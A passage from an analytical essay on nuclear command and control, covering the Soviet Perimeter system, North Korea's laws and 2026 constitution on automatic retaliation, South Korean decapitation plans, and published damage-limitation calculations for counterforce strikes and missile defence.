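Poor communications gave Moscow another reason to build Perimeter. Kalashnikov calculated that after an all-out attack the Soviet Union could have launched only 2% of its missiles, mostly because orders would not have got through. Two Soviet institutes put the figure at 6% and 10%. A single military cable connected Moscow with the Far East. An American promise to spare Soviet leaders would not have fixed this, since an attack on the missile fields alone could have cut many of the same links.

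WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a *Wired* article in which Yarynich and another Russian specialist, Zheleznyakov, said that Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who sees a possible attack on a screen would otherwise have to choose between launching at once and perhaps losing the chance to launch. If Perimeter makes retaliation certain, the leader can switch it on and wait to see whether the warning is real.

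This explanation makes the designers look responsible, which is some reason to doubt it, but it fits what other officials said about the alternatives. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that the basic Soviet plan was to strike first, because the best-informed leaders did not believe their forces could absorb an attack and respond. Compared with that plan, or with launch on warning, Perimeter may have reduced the danger of a mistaken war. If so, an American policy that persuaded Moscow to give up Perimeter without making Soviet forces more likely to survive an attack could have increased that danger.

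The Soviets do not seem to have built Perimeter for coercion, since they kept it secret and it could not frighten an enemy that did not know about it. Even James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, seemed not to know about it when a reporter described it to him years later. "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," he replied, according to an excerpt published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

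### Would American restraint have prevented it?

The United States would have had to act by the early 1970s to stop the Soviets from building the command rockets. Cancelling the Pershing II a decade later could have influenced only the Soviet decisions that followed, such as how much authority to give the bunker and how urgently to test the system.

Even early restraint might not have been enough. Former officials whose accounts Burr and Savranskaya summarise said the Soviet defence industry built more missiles than the armed forces asked for, partly to keep its factories busy. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the interviews, was not fully convinced that industry had so much influence. If he was wrong, some Soviet programmes would have continued whatever Washington did. Perimeter may have depended less on industrial pressure than the missiles did, because the military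 had a real communications problem to solve.

The Soviet military's rejection of the automatic trigger is more encouraging. It came when Kataev and his colleagues thought they were living through "a pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night. Fear alone was not enough to make the generals accept a machine that might start a war by mistake. They could also retaliate with mobile missiles and submarines instead. This suggests that a stronger power can make automation less attractive by leaving some of its rival's forces safe from attack. If the United States had been able to find the mobile missiles, that would have weakened one of Danilevich's main reasons for thinking the automatic system unnecessary.

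### Why Russia kept it

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, required both sides to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991, the United States had eliminated the Pershing II and the Soviet Union had eliminated the SS-20. In a study of superpower crisis stability, Hermann argues that the treaty made a crisis less dangerous, especially from the Soviet point of view, because the Pershings could have destroyed much of the Soviet command system.

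In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, along with 450 Minuteman II missiles that the United States was about to retire. Gorbachev responded the next month by taking Soviet bombers and 503 land-based missiles off alert. In January 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other's countries by the end of May.

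Perimeter survived all of this. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending heavily to modernise it. In 2011, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakaev, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that the system existed and was on duty.

One possible explanation is that restraint works only before a system like this is built. Much of the cost comes at the beginning, so a government may keep a system that it would no longer choose to build. In the worked example above, suppose that building and running the system costs the equivalent of 0.3 percentage points of yearly attack risk, spread over its lifetime, while running it once built costs only 0.05. The extra risk of a false launch is still 0.2. The drawbacks of building the system total 0.5, so a leader who gains 0.6 points from automation will build it. If restraint then cuts the gain to 0.3, the leader would not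 build it from scratch but will still keep it, because the drawbacks of keeping it total only 0.25.

Perimeter should be even easier to keep than the machine in that example. While switched off, it adds very little risk of an accidental launch in peacetime. It is also a spare communications channel, which a military would want even if it did not fear decapitation. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* notes that ordinary command centres can use its rockets to send a normal retaliation order.

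But the history is a poor test of whether restraint takes effect too late, because the United States never gave up the ability to kill Russia's leaders. The Trident II, which gave American submarines the accuracy to attack hardened command posts, arrived in 1990, just as the Pershing II was leaving. Reagan's 1981 directive was still in force when Blair wrote in 1993. The way American planners chose nuclear targets remained virtually unchanged for at least two decades after 1991, according to a government audit cited by the National Security Archive.

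The measures of 1991 and 1994 had little to do with this threat. Bombers take hours to arrive, so they are poorly suited to a surprise attack on a country's leaders. Many of the missiles that came off alert were due for retirement. Crews could restore a missile's old targets within minutes, and neither government could check what the other had loaded. By Blair's account, both countries still had thousands of warheads ready to fire at short notice in 1993, after the first of these measures.

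The Soviet collapse also left parts of the warning network in newly independent countries, and Danilevich complained to Hines and colleagues of lost airfields and too little money for research. He worried that nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could disable control equipment. A calmer relationship with Washington may have reduced the chance of an attack while Russia's decline made it less confident that it could respond to one.

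If Russia had dismantled Perimeter in 1991, it would have relied on American restraint lasting. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it, and both countries became free to build missiles like the Pershing II again. Russia might then have wanted to rebuild Perimeter.

Now that Perimeter is no longer secret, it may also be useful for making threats. In July 2025, the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand during an online argument with Donald Trump, who responded by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. If the Russian government values this kind of attention, it has a reason to keep the system apart from its original purpose.

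Restraint could still make Perimeter less dangerous while it exists. Someone has to switch it on, so the risk of a mistaken launch depends heavily on how often Russian leaders feel threatened enough to do so and how long they leave it running. The INF Treaty did not persuade Moscow to dismantle Perimeter, but it removed one weapon that might have led a frightened leader to activate the system.

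## What official texts say about killing leaders and automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, but North Korea has announced in a public law that an attack on its nuclear command would bring an automatic nuclear strike. South Korean military sources have told reporters of plans to kill Kim Jong Un. Both Koreas make such statements partly to frighten each other, so the statements are better evidence of what each side wants its enemy to believe than of its actual orders and equipment.

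### North Korea's laws of 2013 and 2022

A 2013 law gave Kim, as supreme commander of North Korea's armed forces, the final decision on nuclear use, the Nautilus Institute notes. On paper the law was fairly restrained. It reserved nuclear weapons for deterring or answering an attack by a nuclear state, according to *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. North Korea also promised not to threaten countries without nuclear weapons unless they joined such an attack.

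In September 2022, the parliament replaced that law with one that lists five situations in which North Korea might use nuclear weapons, including an attack on the country's leaders or its nuclear command body. The law covers both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and it allows Kim to fire first if he judges that one is imminent.

Article 3 gives Kim "monolithic command" of the nuclear forces as head of the State Affairs Commission, the top government body. It also creates a command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to help him decide to use nuclear weapons and carry out that decision. If an attack puts the command system "in danger", a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, notes that the provision for an automatic strike was new.

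Article 3 does not mention machines, sensors or computers, and specialists disagree about what "automatically" means. One of the most detailed readings is *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea. The same writers had just finished a study of how Kim could ensure that a launch order would be carried out after his death. He could name a successor. He could let commanders settle the details of a strike he had already ordered, or authorise them to fire if they lost contact with him. He could also delegate authority over short-range weapons but keep control of long-range ones.

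The simplest option in the study, the "automatic" model, is an order that Kim prepares or records in advance and gives to his commanders when he fears an attack is about to remove him. The study interprets the law as mostly describing this model. Surviving officials would not be supposed to reconsider the order, but people would still pass it on and fire the missiles.

A prepared order would suit Kim because it gives nobody else any power until he releases it. A named successor could become a rival, and Kim has replaced his senior officers far more often than his father or grandfather did. But the order works only if he releases it in time, so an enemy who thinks it can surprise him still has a strong reason to try.

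Lee Sangkyu, of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, reads Article 3 differently in *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, published by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN). He thinks it would be excessive to read delegation into the text. He thinks the clause resembles Perimeter, and he expects North Korea to try to build something similar in the long term. Salma Shaheen of King's College London argues nearly the opposite in APLN's *North Korea's Nuclear Use Doctrine*. She says that "automatically" and "immediately" imply pre-delegation, with someone other than Kim launching the weapons. The nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda also suggests, in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, that a senior official might authorise strikes if Kim died.

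The comparison with Perimeter has a technical problem because Perimeter used sensors to detect nuclear explosions, while South Korea has no nuclear weapons and would try to kill Kim with conventional missiles. A North Korean machine built to answer that threat would have to treat ordinary explosions and dead communication lines as signs of his death. Both are common in any war, so the machine would be much more likely than Perimeter to fire by mistake. Lee himself notes that North Korea's early-warning system is weak. Trusted officers with sealed orders would be cheaper and probably safer for Kim, which makes the readings that involve people more plausible, though Kim may not weigh the risks this way.

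Even with officers in charge, the trigger is worryingly loose, because a command system can be "in danger" before anyone has died. In 19FortyFive's *North Korea Showcases to the World Its Dangerous Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, Panda takes the law as a warning that the allies should not expect to escape retaliation by killing Kim or cutting him off from his forces, whether with missiles or a cyberattack. But a cyberattack can be hard to tell from a breakdown, so an officer who took the law literally might have to decide within minutes whether a loss of contact meant war.

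### The 2026 constitution

North Korea wrote its policy of building up nuclear forces into its constitution in September 2023 (DW, *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution*, 2023). The parliament amended the constitution again in March 2026. South Korea released a copy in May, and Pyongyang posted the official text on its Naenara website in November. Reddy (2026) reported in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* that the official text confirmed earlier accounts of Kim's stronger authority.

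Article 89 of North Korea's constitution gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission. He "may delegate" the power to use them to a state command body, according to the translation in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026*. The article does not mention automatic strikes or machines.

News reports in May 2026 said otherwise. Sinkewicz (2026), in *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike*, repeated a report in *The Telegraph* that the constitution now required nuclear retaliation if an enemy assassinated Kim. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, made a similar claim and quoted the sentence about launching "automatically and immediately". But it attributed that sentence to Article 3 of the nuclear policy law, an ordinary statute, and the wording is almost the same as in 2022. The confusion is clearest in Bulin's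 *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, which describes Article 89's power to delegate under that headline.

These reports mixed up two documents. North Korea Leadership Watch's translation contains no launch rule in the chapter on defence or the articles on Kim's powers. It leaves out two articles, but they are in the part on parliamentary procedure, where a launch rule is unlikely to appear. The difference between the documents matters for judging how close North Korea is to automated launch. The 2022 clause requires a strike but doesn't specify who or what carries it out. Article 89 lets Kim decide whether to share his authority, and the recipients are people.

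The two provisions can work together. Kim could prepare a plan, authorise the command body to carry it out if he can no longer give orders, and call the result automatic. That would be pre-delegation, which is closer to Eisenhower's arrangements of the 1950s than to a system in which a machine orders the launch.

Analysts also differ over why Article 89 exists. 38 North's *Quick Take*, published in May 2026, considers it highly probable that nothing changed in practice. It says the article puts into general terms what North Korea had long planned to do in a war or after an attack on its leaders. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) treats the article as new and as a possible response to South Korea's Kill Chain and Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation (KMPR) plans. It also suggests a second motive.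 North Korea is spreading its weapons across more kinds of launcher, some of them mobile, and crews hiding in remote areas may lose contact with Pyongyang. They would need a way to receive a valid order even if Kim were alive.

The two accounts disagree about whether delegating nuclear command is new. The Institute for the Study of War calls this North Korea's first mention of it, while the 38 North commentary finds delegated authority already in the 2022 law. The wording of that law supports the institute's reading, because the command organisation only assists Kim. 38 North's 2022 study also found nothing in the law to suggest that Kim meant to pass launch authority to a successor. The two broader explanations are still broadly compatible, since Kim may have planned for years to answer a decapitation strike and only recently decided to say so in the constitution.

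It is reasonable to infer from all this that Kim fears a decapitation strike, but he would have reasons to publish such texts even if he felt fairly secure. A public threat of guaranteed retaliation helps protect him whether or not anyone has built the means to carry it out. Davenport adds that the parliament is largely symbolic and that its laws are unlikely to stop the government from acting differently when circumstances change.

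### Russia's doctrine

Russia's current nuclear doctrine, which Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024, allows nuclear use after attacks on infrastructure needed for a nuclear response. The 2020 version had nearly the same condition. It would seem to cover command posts, warning radars and communications centres. The doctrine does not list the country's leaders as protected, but an attack on the bunker from which they would order retaliation would presumably meet the condition.

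An attack on the command system has different consequences in Russia than under North Korea's law. In Russia it allows nuclear use, and the president decides whether to go ahead. The Russian text mentions neither an automatic strike nor Perimeter.

| Text | Who commands or decides | After an attack on the command system | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's 2013 law | Kim, as supreme commander | No separate rule | None |
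| North Korea's 2022 law | Kim, with a command body to assist him | A strike "automatically and immediately" | Disputed |
| North Korea's 2026 constitution | Kim, as chairman of the State Affairs Commission | No separate rule | Kim may delegate nuclear use to a command body |
| Russia's 2024 doctrine | The president | Nuclear use becomes possible | None |

Russia does not automatically use nuclear weapons when one of its published conditions for using them is met. Ukraine's 2025 drone attacks on Russian strategic bombers arguably met the condition on infrastructure, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Similarly, North Korea may not do exactly what its law requires.

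Russia's doctrine does not mention Perimeter, although a Russian commander has confirmed that the system exists. Someone who read only the doctrine would conclude that every nuclear launch needed a new presidential decision. So the lack of any mention of such a system in the North Korean texts is weak evidence that Kim does not have or want one.

### South Korean and American plans

South Korea's defence against the North has three parts. Kill Chain is a plan to strike North Korean missiles before they are launched, missile defence is supposed to stop any that are launched, and KMPR is a plan for conventional strikes on the North's leadership in response to a nuclear attack. The South Korean military told lawmakers about KMPR after North Korea's fifth nuclear test, in September 2016. The details are secret, but anonymous military sources described the plan to South Korean reporters, probably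 with permission, according to *South Korea’s “Decapitation” Strategy Against North Korea Has More Risks Than Benefits* (Panda 2022). One said Pyongyang would be "reduced to ashes and removed from the map". Another said the military had set up a special unit to find and kill North Korea's leaders.

The first source also said the attack would come as soon as the North showed any sign of using a nuclear weapon. That is pre-emption, although officials usually present KMPR as retaliation. Kill Chain makes the distinction even less clear because, according to Panda, South Korean planning under that name includes pre-emptive strikes on the leadership as well as on missiles. Holding back his nuclear weapons therefore does not clearly keep Kim safe, since he also has to avoid looking as if he might use them.

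North Korea's 2022 law has the same defect. It lets Kim launch if he thinks South Korea is about to strike, just as South Korea may strike if it thinks he is about to launch. In a crisis, each side would take precautions, such as moving missiles out of storage or sending leaders to bunkers, which the other could easily mistake for the last step before an attack.

American statements have been less specific. The Trump administration said in its 2018 review of nuclear policy that Kim's regime could not survive any use of its nuclear weapons, and the Biden administration repeated the statement in its October 2022 review. After North Korea passed its new law in September 2022, the United States and South Korea promised an "overwhelming and decisive response" to any nuclear attack. South Korea's military warned more bluntly in October 2023 that the North's regime would end if it used nuclear weapons,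 according to The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Specifies 'Nuclear Force' in Constitution*.

A government can end a regime without killing its leader, so Washington could keep this threat and still promise not to target Kim personally. But Davenport reports that the United States and South Korea have simulated decapitation strikes in joint exercises, so Kim has reason to think their plans go beyond their official statements.

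South Korean presidents have changed how they talk about KMPR more readily than they have changed the plan. Moon Jae-in, who was trying to negotiate with Kim, renamed it Overwhelming Response. Yoon Suk-yeol, who took office in May 2022, restored the old name and put new emphasis on attacking the leadership. Lee Jae Myung, president since June 2025, has been much more conciliatory. According to the Institute for the Study of War, he has removed propaganda loudspeakers from the border, suggested reviving a no-fly zone there and withdrawn troops from guard posts. Cole reports that in August 2026 he also called for negotiations to replace the Korean War armistice.

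Those steps all concern the border or diplomacy. There has been no public sign that Lee has dropped Kill Chain or KMPR or disbanded the leadership-attack unit, and in June 2026 the institute still described both plans as threats that Kim had to plan around. South Korea also kept developing missiles. It tested a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres at more than five times the speed of sound, and North Korea tested its own missile in protest on 3 October.

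### The case for giving up attacks on leaders

Panda argued in August 2022 that the risks of threatening to kill Kim had come to outweigh the benefits. South Korea devised KMPR when the North's arsenal was small. Since then, North Korea has begun mass-producing warheads and launchers and has built more accurate missiles, which it could fire at the bases and command posts that KMPR depends on. South Korea could scatter its own missiles and keep more of them ready to fire, but North Korea could respond by building more missiles.

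The attack might also miss. Kim has many homes and bunkers, and South Korea may not know which one he is in. In 2003 the United States tried to kill Saddam Hussein at the start of the invasion of Iraq and failed because its intelligence was wrong. If South Korea made the same mistake, Kim would be alive, sure that his enemies wanted him dead, and still in command of nuclear weapons. He could then see no reason to hold back in a conflict he had meant to keep limited.

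Kim could reach the same conclusion even if nobody was trying to kill him. In any large war, South Korea would probably bomb underground military sites. If a bomb fell near his shelter, he would be more likely to see it as an assassination attempt after years of public talk about decapitation.

Panda's last argument bears most directly on automated launch. He warned that continued emphasis on decapitation, especially before any nuclear use, would give Kim a reason to delegate launch authority despite the political risk of trusting his generals. The law passed three weeks later, and Article 89 followed in 2026. The prediction seems to have been correct, but it was a modest one because Kim was probably moving in this direction anyway. In April 2022, before Yoon took office, Kim said that his weapons were for repelling an attack as well as deterring one, and in June he hinted at delegation in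 a meeting with his military leaders. Yoon's threats may have affected the timing or the wording.

It also concerns delegation to people. The same fear could lead Kim to delegate launch to a machine if he distrusted his officers enough, but Panda did not claim that it would.

The smallest change the allies could make in response to this argument would be to stop talking about killing Kim. They would give up almost nothing, and it might make Kim slightly less likely to misread a stray bomb. Moon came close to this when he renamed the plan, but the missiles stayed in place, North Korea's arsenal kept growing, and the next president brought the old language back. The arsenal's growth gives little hope that words alone would change Kim's plans for retaliation, though it doesn't show that quieter language was useless, since he had many other reasons to build weapons.

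Ending the exercises would go further. Kim's forces can observe at least some of what the allies practise, so they could notice if decapitation drills stopped. Ending them would also leave fewer peacetime drills that might look like the start of an attack. South Korean and American forces would lose some skill at a difficult mission, although they could begin training again within months.

Disbanding the special unit would be a clearer gesture because the unit, unlike an ordinary missile brigade, exists only to kill the North's leaders. But the unit may not be essential, since South Korea has plenty of precision missiles and would rely heavily on them in an attack on Kim. If Kim believes the missiles are the main danger, he will not feel much safer once the unit is gone. He also could not easily check whether its members had moved to another special forces unit with the same skills.

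The allies could formally pledge never to attack North Korea's leaders, even after a nuclear attack, or they could pledge only not to attack them first and keep KMPR as a threat of retaliation. The narrower pledge looks better. It would protect Kim for as long as he did not use nuclear weapons, which is the behaviour the allies want, and South Korea would not have to promise safety to a man who had just destroyed one of its cities. To be consistent with the pledge, Seoul would need to remove leadership targets from Kill Chain and stop describing KMPR as a response to mere signs of an attack. Washington would have to join, since an American strike could also kill Kim, and it could add the pledge to the written security assurances it has offered Pyongyang in past talks.

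Panda's proposal is more modest. He wants South Korea to abandon its emphasis on killing Kim and instead prepare to make limited nuclear attacks fail, through missile defence, hardened bases, concealment and civil defence. He would keep threats of punishment for massive nuclear use and turn the surveillance and missiles meant for KMPR against North Korean missile launchers.

That last proposal would give Kim less reason to build a system that fires after his death, but more reason to fire early. The effect depends largely on when South Korea would shoot. Panda means counter-battery fire, which attacks launchers after they begin firing and threatens Kim less than Kill Chain does. But the same equipment could serve either purpose, and Kim would have to guess which one South Korea intended.

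### The case for keeping the threat

KMPR is based on the idea that Kim, who rules alone, may care less about his army or his economy than most leaders would. A threat to bomb factories or military bases might not stop him from using one or two nuclear weapons in a war he was losing, but a threat to kill him is harder for him to accept. Because South Korea has no nuclear weapons, this is also the most severe punishment it can threaten without asking Washington. Giving up that threat could strengthen calls for a South Korean bomb, which are already popular in opinion polls.

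If Kim were the only person who could order a launch, killing him quickly might also prevent a nuclear war and save a great many lives. Panda acknowledges this appeal. It is the strongest reason for keeping the plan, and the one North Korea has tried hardest to remove. Under the 2022 law and Article 89, someone else will fire if Kim cannot. If the allies believe this, they can no longer count on decapitation to limit damage, and it may bring on the attack they wanted to prevent. If they doubt it, the texts protect Kim less, and he has more reason to set up a real system for launching without him and prove to his enemies that it works.

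The 2022 38 North study raises that possibility. It says a prepared order may do little to deter an attack on Kim if there are doubts about whether it would work in a war, and that he might then feel he has to use his weapons early or lose them. A South Korean planner could find this encouraging, since a clumsy command system is easier to break. Acting on it would be a gamble with very high stakes, because the planner would have to be right about a system that no outsider has seen.

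The threat to kill Kim is probably most useful against limited nuclear use. After a massive attack, the allies would almost certainly destroy his government whatever they had promised, and he knows that. After a single small explosion at sea or on an airfield, they might hesitate, and an explicit threat to his life could make him less confident that they would hesitate. But carrying out the threat would also be most reckless then, because Kim would still have most of his arsenal, and officers with instructions to use it if he died. He may therefore reasonably suspect that the allies would not go through with it.

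South Korea can threaten to kill Kim in retaliation for a nuclear attack without also threatening to kill him pre-emptively. A pre-emptive strike adds to deterrence only if he is about to launch, and even then South Korea must find him and his death must stop his orders from being carried out. In every other situation, the threat of such a strike makes it less safe for him to hold back. The retaliatory threat is worth keeping unless a much better substitute appears, but the pre-emptive threat seems to do more harm than good. South Korean officers could fairly object that Kim would not trust the distinction, because the same missiles serve both purposes.

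### What happened to other leaders in 2026

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Sinkewicz recounts that an Israeli strike in Tehran then killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, during a joint operation with the United States. The News quotes the historian Andrei Lankov, who called Iran "the wake-up call" for North Korea.

Lankov was commenting on the belief that the automatic strike had just entered the constitution, but North Korea had adopted that wording more than three years before Khamenei's death. Events in Iran could still have influenced Article 89, because the power to delegate was absent from the 2023 constitution and present in the text that followed the March 2026 session. However, according to the 38 North commentary, that text probably combines amendments from several sessions, including some in 2024 and 2025, so the clause may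 be older than the war.

Whatever effect the events of 2026 had on the constitution, they made an American promise to spare Kim much harder to believe. Washington has shown that it will help to remove a foreign leader by force when it sees an advantage and expects to succeed. In the worked example earlier, a leader had to be 80% sure of a pledge before giving up automated launch. If the events cut that confidence to 40%, the expected yearly risk of attack under human control would be 0.8%. Automation would remove 0.4 points of risk while adding 0.2, so the leader would automate even if the pledge were sincere.

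Neither Venezuela nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so Kim could conclude that his arsenal already protects him and that he doesn't need to automate its launch. He could also see how quickly the attackers reached Iran's leaders and decide that his arsenal's value depends on arrangements for using it without him. Either conclusion would make him less willing to disarm, but only the second would push him toward delegation or automation.

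South Korea took part in neither operation, so a promise from Seoul might have lost less credibility. But Kim would expect the United States, South Korea's ally, to join any war, and Yoon's reversal of Moon's policy showed that one president's restraint does little to bind the next. A pledge made now would need to come with changes that Kim's forces could observe, and changing decapitation exercises would be the easiest first step.

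## What calculations say restraint would cost

If the United States and South Korea promised to spare Kim Jong Un, they would mainly lose a threat. If they gave up attacks on his nuclear weapons, or limited their missile defences, they would also lose protection in a war. Analysts have tried to calculate how much protection such attacks and defences provide, and their results depend heavily on whether an attack would hit the enemy's missiles before they launch.

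### How analysts estimate damage limitation

The calculation starts with the enemy's arsenal and subtracts from it. An attacker finds some of the missiles and destroys some of those it finds. Missile defences stop some of the ones that the enemy then launches, and the rest arrive. If each missile carries one warhead, the expected number arriving is

N × (1 − L × K) × (1 − h)ⁿ

Here N is the number of missiles, L the share the attacker locates, K the chance that it destroys a missile it has located, h the chance that one interceptor hits, and n the number of interceptors fired at each missile. Suppose a state has 20 mobile missiles and the attacker destroys nine in ten of those it locates. If the attacker locates half of them, 11 survive. If it locates 89%, 4 survive.

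The formula assumes that every surviving missile works and that somebody orders its launch. Glaser and Fetter (2016), who studied American nuclear strategy toward China, point out that destroying even part of a command system would reduce the share of surviving weapons the other side could fire, which is one military reason for decapitation.

It is a matter of judgement how few warheads must arrive for the effort to count as a success, so Glaser and Fetter use a range. The upper end is 40 megatons detonated on American cities, which would kill about 20% of the population. They set the lower end at ten medium-sized warheads on ten cities, because the collapse of power, transport and communications could do far more harm than the explosions.

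Glaser and Fetter separate damage limitation from deterrence because an American president would not risk ten cities to win a dispute. Damage limitation matters when a leader already thinks a nuclear attack is coming and has to choose between possibly suffering a full attack and certainly suffering a smaller one.

### Destroying silos

A silo cannot move, so the attacker's main problem is accuracy. Analysts measure it by circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the target within which half of the warheads land. Each warhead also has a lethal radius, R, within which it destroys a silo of a given strength. The chance that one working warhead succeeds is

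1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

A warhead with a lethal radius of 200 metres and a CEP of 200 metres (half of such warheads would land within that distance of the aim point) has a 50% chance of destroying its target. Halving the CEP raises that chance to 94%. A bigger bomb would need eight times the yield to achieve the same result, because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield.

*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (Press 2023) estimates how better accuracy has made Russian silos more vulnerable. Two warheads from American Minuteman III missiles had about a 79% chance of destroying a silo in 1985 and have about a 96% chance today. These estimates assume a 335-kiloton warhead, a silo that can withstand blast pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch, and a CEP that has fallen from 183 to 120 metres. If two warheads were aimed at each of 200 such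 silos, the expected number of survivors would fall from 42 to 8. Better accuracy also reduces the danger that one warhead's explosion will destroy the next, so an attacker can now send a third warhead to each silo. If the third had the same odds as the first two, fewer than two of the 200 silos would be expected to survive.

Submarine missiles have improved even more. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, estimates that a single submarine-launched warhead had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. Inside Science reported 80% for one case in Lieber's research, so the figure depends on the assumptions, but the increase is large either way.

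### Finding mobile missiles

Mobile launchers are much harder to attack. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft flew roughly 1,000 sorties searching for Iraq's 30 or so mobile Scud launchers without a confirmed kill, and Iraq fired 88 missiles. Glaser and Fetter recount this but do not consider it decisive, because China's intercontinental missiles are far bigger than Scuds and travel with support vehicles, and a nuclear warhead does not have to land as close as a conventional bomb. They estimated that destroying the 25 Chinese mobile missiles that could then reach the United States would take as few as 25 American weapons if the missiles were found standing still, or 100 to 300 if they were moving along roads.

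Finding China's mobile launchers was the hard part. A network of radar satellites able to follow them across the country would have cost at least $100 billion, and China could have responded with decoys, tunnels and jamming. Glaser and Fetter concluded that China could defeat this tracking if it sent its missiles into the field early in a crisis and could launch them from unprepared sites.

They also thought the United States had little to gain from the ability to limit damage, because American and Japanese conventional forces could already deter a large Chinese attack on Japan. Pursuing that ability could lead to accidental and unauthorised launches, because a government that fears for its command system may turn to pre-delegation or launch on warning. They advised Washington to stop pursuing it.

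Green and Long replied that damage limitation was far more feasible than Glaser and Fetter believed and could make a vital contribution to American strategy. The Cold War record gives them some support. At times the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and it had some success locating Soviet mobile missiles from their radio signals. But Glaser and Fetter's conclusion about China has held up well. They based their calculations on a force of about 45 missiles able to reach American cities, and China has since built hundreds of new silos.

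North Korea would be easier to search because it has just over a quarter of Iraq's area and much weaker air defences than China. But it is mountainous and has many tunnels, and its newer missiles use solid fuel. The Heritage Foundation's *North Korea* notes that solid fuel shortens the time a launcher spends in the open and removes the fuel trucks that satellites might spot.

AI could help mainly by raising L, since software can search sensor data for the shape of a launcher or the habits of its crew. Press thinks the trend favours the side hunting for launchers. He notes a debate over whether AI would be equally good at deception, but adds that even sceptics expect the operators of nuclear forces to become less confident that their weapons would survive.

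The blogger pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* is explicitly a scenario. It imagines the mid-2030s, when AI might make satellites, interceptors and guidance so cheap that the United States or China could prepare a disarming strike within two to five years of gaining a large enough lead. Its timetable already looks slow for software, since AI agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. But either country would still have to build and launch a great deal of hardware.

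It also notes that today a mobile launcher parked at its base is a fixed target, so an attacker needs to track it only after it leaves. A surprise attack in peacetime, before launchers disperse, would therefore need much less AI than an attack in a crisis. A government can reduce this danger by keeping launchers in the field, but then it has to trust more crews with live weapons.

No public source gives a reliable value of L for Russia or North Korea. Press writes that nobody outside a few Pentagon offices can measure the balance precisely, and that Russia and China are probably unsure how well their own forces would survive.

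### A worked exchange

Suppose an adversary has 20 long-range missiles with one warhead each, and the defender has 40 interceptors, each with an independent 50% chance of a hit. These numbers are illustrative but not far from the real ones. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) cites an estimate that North Korea may soon be able to attack with 20 intercontinental missiles. The Heritage Foundation (2022) counts 44 American ground-based interceptors, with another 20 planned by the late 2020s.

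If the defender strikes first and destroys 16 missiles, it can fire four interceptors at each of the 4 that remain. Each missile then has a 6.25% chance of getting through, so the expected number of warheads that arrive is 0.25, and there is about a 23% chance that at least one arrives. The defender has 24 interceptors left.

If the adversary fires all 20 missiles first, the defender has only two interceptors for each. Every missile then has a 25% chance of getting through, and 5 warheads arrive on average. The strike therefore prevents an average of 4.75 warheads from arriving, but only if it hits the missiles before they launch.

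| Assumption | Warheads arriving if the strike comes first | Warheads arriving if all 20 missiles are fired first |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.25 | 5 |
| No interceptors | 4 | 20 |
| Each interceptor has a 20% chance of a hit | 1.6 | 12.8 |
| The interceptors all hit or all miss, with equal chances | 2 | 10 |
| Three warheads on each missile | 1.5 | 40 |

The fourth row matters because real interceptors do not fail independently. A decoy that fools one will probably fool the next, in which case firing four at the same missile adds little. The last row assumes the defender fires three interceptors at each of the 12 surviving warheads, or one at each of 40 warheads while another 20 go unopposed. The Heritage Foundation says analysts expect North Korea's Hwasong-17 missile to carry three or four warheads.

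The effect of automation on this exchange depends on when the machine launches. Suppose that killing the adversary's leaders would stop half of the 4 surviving missiles from being fired. The expected number of warheads arriving would fall from 0.25 to 0.125. A machine that launched the survivors after the leaders' deaths would bring it back to 0.25, leaving the defender only slightly worse off here. A machine that fired everything on warning would raise it to 5, which would wipe out the whole benefit of striking first.

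A fearful government could also launch early without an automated system, and the defender's plans may make that more likely. If the adversary would fire all 20 missiles in 30% of wars if the defender renounced these strikes, an average of 1.5 warheads would arrive per war. A defender that instead planned to strike at the start of every war would reduce that average only if it caught the missiles on the ground at least 74% of the time. If the adversary would otherwise fire in just 10% of wars, the defender would have to succeed about 95% of the time.

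These figures are somewhat biased toward restraint, because a real defender could wait for evidence that the adversary was about to launch. Waiting would keep it from attacking an adversary that meant to hold back, but would also give the adversary more time to fire. North Korea's weak warning system makes a strike more likely to arrive before it can launch. Russia's satellites and radars make that much less likely, and Russia has far more missiles.

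### What counterforce restraint would look like

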